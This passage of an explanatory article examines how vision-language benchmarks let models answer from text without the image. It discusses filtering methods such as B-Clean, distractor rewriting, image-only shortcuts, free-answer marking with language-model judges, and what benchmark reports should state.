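Fewer lucky guesses can explain about half of GPT-4o's drop. If the model could answer some questions and guessed at random on the rest, a score of 64.7% with four options means that it could answer 53%. With the longer lists, the same ability would give a score of 59.0%. The other 5 points may come from more tempting distractors, or from questions where the model could rule out most of four options but not most of a longer list. Adding options therefore reduces lucky guesses, but it doesn't force a model to use the image.

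MMMU-Pro also has a version in which the question and options appear inside a screenshot or photograph, which tests whether a model can read them there. This format doesn't remove the text-only prior, because a model that reads the text correctly has the same words to work with.

MMMU-Pro's filtering works less well against newer models. In tests by Asadi and colleagues, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered between 45 and 50% of the benchmark's questions without the images. A filter can only remove questions that the models used for filtering could answer, and newer models know more and may have seen the benchmark during training.

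### B-Clean and the cost of luck

Asadi and colleagues therefore propose filtering each benchmark again for the models under comparison. Their method, B-Clean, works as follows:

1. Run every candidate model on the benchmark without images, and without telling it that they are missing.
2. Remove each question that at least one candidate answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any public training set, and remove whatever else it can answer.
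4. Test all the candidates with images on the questions that remain.

The third step resembles the Test-set Stress-Test of Brown and colleagues, which also trains a text-only model to find patterns. Asadi and colleagues skipped the third step when they applied B-Clean to three benchmarks, and the other steps removed about three quarters of the questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Removed | Left |
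|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 1,042 | 77.0% | 240 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 74.3% | 514 |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 75.3% | 428 |

*Effect of B-Clean with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro as candidates, from Asadi and colleagues.*

A single correct answer is enough to remove a question, so luck plays a large part. If $m$ models guess independently among $k$ options, the share of questions that at least one of them gets right is

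$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^m.$$

Three random guessers would remove 49% of five-option questions and 58% of four-option questions. Asadi and colleagues describe MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM as five-option tests, so random guessing would remove nearly half of the questions on those two benchmarks even if the text gave no clue to the answers.

They describe MMMU-Pro as a four-option test, but Yue and colleagues use the four-option version only for comparison and base the official score on the versions with longer option lists and with screenshots. Lucky guesses would remove 58% of the questions in the four-option version but at most 34% in the version with longer lists, so anyone repeating the calculation needs to know which version the models received.

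The removed share therefore overstates the share of questions that models can answer from text. Suppose that at least one of the three models can answer some of MicroVQA's questions from their text, and that all three guess at random on the rest. All three would guess wrong on 51% of those remaining questions, which would then stay in the benchmark. Since 23% of the benchmark survived, the guessed questions must have made up about 45% of it, leaving 55% that models could answer from text. On this rough estimate, B-Clean also removed about half of the questions that needed the image.

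The questions that the three models answered correctly without the image also overlapped very little on MicroVQA. If the models' successes had been independent, 219 questions would have remained after filtering, and 240 did. On MedXpertQA-MM, the expected number was 354 and the actual number was 514. If all three models could answer a large group of MicroVQA questions from text, there would have been more overlap, so many of the removals probably reflect one model's luck or its particular preferences.

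Repeating the blind runs would reduce the number of questions removed because of lucky guesses. If B-Clean removed a question only when the same model was right in all three independent runs, with the options reordered each time, random guessing by three models would remove about 2% of five-option questions. But repetition won't reveal when a model chooses an option for its content, regardless of order, and is right by coincidence.

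### Why filtering keeps the misleading questions

B-Clean keeps only the questions that every candidate model got wrong or didn't answer without the images. A candidate that gave the same answers with the images would therefore score zero on the cleaned benchmark, while random guessing would score 20% on five-option questions.

Filtering can therefore spoil a balanced benchmark. On MMSci's questions about whole figures, a model that picks a caption without seeing the figure should be wrong about three quarters of the time, so its text-only prior gives it no advantage on average. If the makers removed every question the model answered correctly this way, the caption it picked would be wrong on all the remaining questions.

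| Model | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 61.5 → 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 → 68.2 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 63.5 → 22.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 → 72.8 | 77.8 → 52.3 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

*Accuracy with images in percent, before and after B-Clean, from Asadi and colleagues.*

GPT-5.1's score of 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA is below chance, but it is a poor estimate of how well the model does on questions for which it needs the image. With the images, GPT-5.1 answered about 641 questions correctly on the full benchmark. Only 37 of those were among the 240 questions that survived cleaning, so about 604 were among the 802 that B-Clean removed. GPT-5.1 had answered 456 of the 802 correctly without the image. Even if it got all of those right again, it also got at least 148 of the other 346 right, or 43%. It had failed these 346 without the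 image, and B-Clean removed them because a Gemini model had succeeded.

Questions with a wrong key are also likely to survive filtering, because a model that reasons well from the text will choose a different answer. If 3% of MicroVQA's keys were wrong and no model matched them, these questions would make up 13% of the cleaned version. Wrong keys are common enough for this to matter. When Piercy and colleagues had 34 annotators re-answer all 1,549 questions in the video benchmark LVBench, the correct answer changed on 313 of the 1,530 answerable questions. Most of these changes rewrote the text of the answer, but on 94 questions the correct answer was a different existing option.

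Wang and colleagues encountered both problems when they built a 1,000-question subset, also called MedQA-MM, from three of the medical benchmarks they had audited. They checked that the images were available, scored the questions for difficulty and dependence on the image, and repaired or removed questions with shortcuts. The subset contains 22.6% of the 4,432 candidates.

| Input | Six original benchmarks | Repaired subset |
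|---|---|---|
| Options only | 29.71 | 12.33 |
| Question and options | 53.96 | 5.21 |
| Image and options | 43.84 | 28.47 |
| Everything | 62.63 | 26.59 |

*Average accuracy in percent, from Wang and colleagues.*

A text-only score of 5.21% is far below the 20% or more that guessing would score on these benchmarks. If the models answered every question, their answers would still be informative, because they would nearly always be wrong. With five options, someone who ruled out the model's blind answer and guessed among the other four would score almost 24%. The low score shows that the makers removed the questions on which text leads to the correct answer, but not that the remaining text has no influence.

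Adding the question to the image and options lowers accuracy on the subset by 1.9 points, although it raises accuracy on the original benchmarks by 18.8 points. The drop could be a result of selection, because the subset's makers favoured questions whose text had not helped. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the question text as a contributing factor in 32 of 300 sampled errors. Three medical experts reviewed 100 of its classifications and agreed with 92. In a separate sample of 70 errors, the most common main cause was a flaw in the question or its data, which accounted for 29.

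### What a filtered score can rank

Asadi and colleagues present B-Clean as a way to compare the candidate models with one another, not as a measure of absolute ability. Adding a fourth candidate would remove more questions and could change every score. A model outside the group would also have an unfair advantage, because the test would still include the questions that it alone can answer from text.

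Model rankings also need a margin of error. After cleaning, Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks, but GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed places on two of them. Asadi and colleagues take this change as a sign that text had inflated the original ranking. However, the two models differed by only about 5 questions out of 428 on the cleaned MMMU-Pro and about 10 out of 514 on the cleaned MedXpertQA-MM, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

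An alternative is to keep every question and report results separately for those where the text-only prior favours the correct answer and those where it doesn't, as in a fair test of BUZZY. No question would then be removed because of one lucky guess.

### Rewriting the question and the distractors

Some questions need only a small change. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* cites a map question that asks for the capital of Nebraska. Asking for the capital of the highlighted area instead would make the map necessary. Another question asks for the shape of a "round dirt circle", and deleting "round" and "circle" would remove the answer from the question.

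Distractors are harder to repair because a new one must be tempting but still wrong. AutoConverter, the system that Zhang and colleagues built from several copies of GPT-4o, works in five steps:

1. Five specialised proposers write distractors based on different kinds of mistake, using the image, the question and the correct answer.
2. A reviewer criticises each distractor, and the proposer revises it.
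3. A selector picks the three that seem hardest.
4. An evaluator rates from 1 to 5 how confident it is that the question has exactly one correct answer.
5. If the rating is below 4, a refiner changes the distractors, up to three times.

| Distractors | Average accuracy | Correctness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 41.8 | 4.59 |
| One simple prompt to GPT-4o | 46.0 | 4.59 |
| AutoConverter | 40.7 | 4.69 |
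| AutoConverter without the refiner | 37.8 | 4.28 |

*Accuracy of four VLMs with images, in percent, on questions from MMMU, from Zhang and colleagues. The rating is GPT-4o's, out of 5.*

The last row shows why difficulty alone is a bad target. Without the refiner, the questions were hardest, but more of them appeared to have a second correct answer. People who checked 2,400 questions from 20 converted datasets found that 95% of those rated 5 were valid, compared with 51% of those rated 1 or 2. More than half of the errors came from the original datasets.

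All of these accuracies were measured with the images, so they don't show whether AutoConverter removed text cues. A distractor might make models fail even with the image because its wording is more attractive, which would strengthen a misleading prior. Running the same models without the images on the old and new distractors would test this. Running them on the options alone would also show whether GPT-4o's writing style makes the distractors recognisable.

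Piercy and colleagues reproduce two items from EgoSchema, a benchmark of first-person videos, as examples of questions that Gemini answers without the video. Both show what a style cue can look like. In the first, the correct answer is a plain sentence saying that the person uses a clay mould to shape the clay into bricks, while two distractors begin with "Carefully" and a third describes how the person "skillfully uses" a kiln. In the second, three distractors begin with "Casually", "Carefully" and "Enthusiastically". Both items also have content cues, which would remain if an editor fixed only the style. The first question mentions the clay mould, which appears only in the correct answer, and the second asks for two materials when only the correct answer names two.

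*MicroVQA* (2025) found that standard ways of turning questions and answers about microscope images into multiple-choice items created language shortcuts. For its own items, a language model first wrote them using an optimised prompt, and an AI agent called RefineBot then revised them to remove the shortcuts. The best model at the time scored 53% with the images.

Later models can still answer many of the revised questions without the images. In tests by Asadi and colleagues, the three B-Clean candidates scored between 32 and 45% this way, against about 20% by chance. One round of rewriting therefore doesn't protect a benchmark permanently. These scores don't show that RefineBot failed, because the original wording might have produced even higher ones, and the newer models may have seen the public benchmark. As Asadi and colleagues point out, MicroVQA also looked for shortcuts by asking a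 model to guess, and that prompt can miss some of them.

### When the image and options are enough

Test makers who concentrate on text cues can leave in place a weakness that Chao and colleagues found in Visual7W. Often only one option fitted the picture, so the question was unnecessary. Hao Zhang, Chen Li and Basura Fernando called this easy option bias in the title of a 2025 paper that Piercy and colleagues cite.

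Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, looked for it in 23 benchmarks. They replaced an input with the same kind of input from another item, rather than removing it, and kept the original options. In one example, a picture shows two creatures, and the options are kinds of relationship between species. The model still picks the correct relationship when the question is replaced with one asking where a giraffe is.

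| Benchmark | Everything correct | Wrong image | Wrong question | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 90 | 56 | 50 | 50 |
| MMMU | 45 | 38 | 31 | 27 |
| AI2D | 77 | 61 | 30 | 26 |
| MMBench, Chinese version | 80 | 34 | 70 | 28 |

*Accuracy in percent for a majority vote of three Cambrian-1 models, from Madaan and colleagues.*

On MMBench, the models score 70% with the wrong question, only 10 points below their full accuracy. A blind test would miss this problem, since they score only 34% with the wrong image. Newer models show the same pattern. Qwen3-VL-8B scores 88% on the normal items and 75% with the wrong question. The researchers also found that models could use the image and options to answer without the right question on MMStar and MMMU-Pro, which both have text filters.

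They conclude that efforts to remove text shortcuts have inadvertently created image shortcuts. The comparison doesn't establish this, because it covers different benchmarks rather than the same benchmark before and after filtering. The image shortcuts may have existed before the filtering.

A high score when the model is given the wrong question is a problem when the benchmark claims to test whether the model understands the question. It isn't a flaw in caption matching, where the figure and the captions are meant to be enough.

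A model clearly fails when it ignores a question that rules out every option but one. Madaan and colleagues asked for the air temperature on a cold, rainy day and offered the options salty, sour, sweet and none. The model chose "sour" with full confidence because it matched the picture, and dismissed the question as a distraction. Madaan and colleagues give examples from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but don't measure how often this happens.

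Averages can hide text shortcuts too. On questions about COCO photographs, the models scored 54% on relative location when only the image was wrong, compared with 32% when both the image and the question were wrong. On counting, they scored 4% when only the image was wrong, compared with 22% when both were wrong. The overall average was therefore only slightly above chance. The very low counting score may come from swapping the images, since a model that counts correctly in an unrelated picture will usually get the wrong number.

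Madaan and colleagues suggest designing questions so that changing one input changes the answer. POPE asks about both present and absent objects in the same photographs, so neither the photograph alone nor a general preference for "yes" is enough to answer correctly. Goyal and colleagues balanced VQA similarly in 2016, using two photographs for one question. For four-option items, test makers could combine both ideas by using several images with each question and several questions with each image, while keeping the same options. This avoids the selection effects of a filter but requires much more material.

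### Asking for an answer without options

Removing the options prevents a model from comparing them, but it doesn't remove the prior that comes from the question. One LVBench question asks which floor the Tokyo viewing platform Shibuya Sky is on, and a model that knows this can answer without the options or the video. An open-ended benchmark therefore still needs a blind test.

Withholding the options also requires a way to mark free answers. Matching words works poorly. Zhang and colleagues found that the official VQAv2 program gave GPT-4o 32%, but the score rose to 88% when people corrected the program's marking mistakes. Using a language model as the judge is better, but the result depends on the judge. When they used two versions of GPT-4o to mark the same answers to another benchmark, the newer version's scores were consistently 6% higher. The ranking of the 12 models stayed the same,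 so such scores are safer for comparing models within one experiment than for comparing results across experiments.

Piercy and colleagues compared open-ended and multiple-choice scores on six video benchmarks. The table shows their results for Gaia, a proprietary agent that searches a video in several steps before answering. A judge rated each open-ended answer from 0 to 100 by comparing it with the text of the correct option, and answers rated at least 80 counted as correct.

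| Benchmark | Options from the start | Free answer, Claude judge | Free answer, GPT judge | Matched to an option | Options at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 85.5 | 55.5 | 55.2 | 78.4 | 85.5 |
| EgoSchema | 81.0 | 18.2 | 24.2 | 72.8 | 80.8 |
| LVBench | 82.3 | 58.7 | 53.3 | 67.8 | 79.2 |
| QBench-Video | 68.3 | 51.6 | 55.2 | 60.8 | 65.6 |
| Perception Test | 80.6 | 64.1 | 70.9 | 73.6 | 78.9 |
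| Video-MME v2 | 67.8 | 41.6 | 35.6 | 47.2 | 66.6 |

*Accuracy of Gaia in percent, from Piercy and colleagues. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini.*

The free answers score much lower, but exploiting the options may not account for the whole gap. EgoSchema's options are long summaries, and a model can describe a video correctly without covering everything in the correct option. The judges also differ by up to 11.9 points on identical answers, and neither is always stricter. The threshold matters even more, since the multiple-choice advantage, averaged over all systems and judges, is 13.0 points if a rating of 50 is enough to count as correct and 42.2 points if 90 is required.

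By contrast, marking the same answers again with the same judge changes the scores very little. A report that gives only the variation between repeated markings would therefore make the scores look much more certain than they are.

### Matching the answer or delaying the options

A compromise is to let the model answer freely and have another language model choose the option that best fits the answer. Piercy and colleagues gave this matcher the question, the options and the free answer, but not the video. The matcher could also reply that no option fitted, which counted as wrong. On EgoSchema, this raised Gaia's score to 72.8%, because an incomplete summary can still be closer to the correct option than to any distractor.

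Matching can reintroduce the text-only prior, though. If the free-form answer is vague, the matcher may pick the option that seems most plausible for the question. A tester could check for this by giving the matcher empty or irrelevant answers. The matcher should find no match, and any preference for the correct option would show that some of the matched score comes from the text.

Piercy and colleagues introduced Option-Delayed Replay, which lets the original model choose an option. The agent first searches the video and answers without seeing the options, while the program saves each step. The program then returns to a chosen step and shows the agent the options. If that is the last step, the agent can't search further and must choose based on what it has already found.

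Across six benchmarks, three agents scored within 3.4 points of their usual multiple-choice results when they saw the options only at the last step instead of from the start. Revealing the options late also beat matching in 17 of the 18 comparisons. For Gaia, it recovered 79 to 100% of the gap between open-ended and multiple-choice accuracy. Most of the multiple-choice advantage therefore comes from having the options when picking an answer, rather than from using them to guide the search.

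Replaying an agent's run from halfway showed that the options could still change how it searched. It searched for clips in 10.1% of next steps, up from 4.0%, and inspected frames in 70.2%, down from 76.2%. It didn't stop earlier or look at different parts of the video.

Option-Delayed Replay keeps the options from influencing the search, but they can still influence the final choice because the agent sees their wording, lengths and contrasts before it answers. In the MMSci item about DNA marks, a VLM could describe the figure correctly, then see caption C and choose it anyway.

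### What a benchmark report should state

Piercy and colleagues recommend reporting blind scores and simple rules based on the text, and Wang and colleagues recommend reporting every combination of inputs and the status of each repair. Together with the problems described above, this suggests a short list:

- the number of options in each item, and the chance level calculated from the actual items
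- full, blind and options-only accuracy for the same model, and its accuracy with the image and options but no question
- the exact prompts, the rules for reading answers, and the share of refusals and unreadable replies
- for a filter, the models and dates, the number of runs, the share of items removed, and the share that random guessing would have removed
- accuracy on the removed items as well as the remaining ones
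- for rewritten items, blind accuracy before and after the change, and the number that specialists checked
- how many keys people verified without first seeing the recorded answer
- for free answers, the version of the judge, the threshold for a correct answer, and the scores from a second judge
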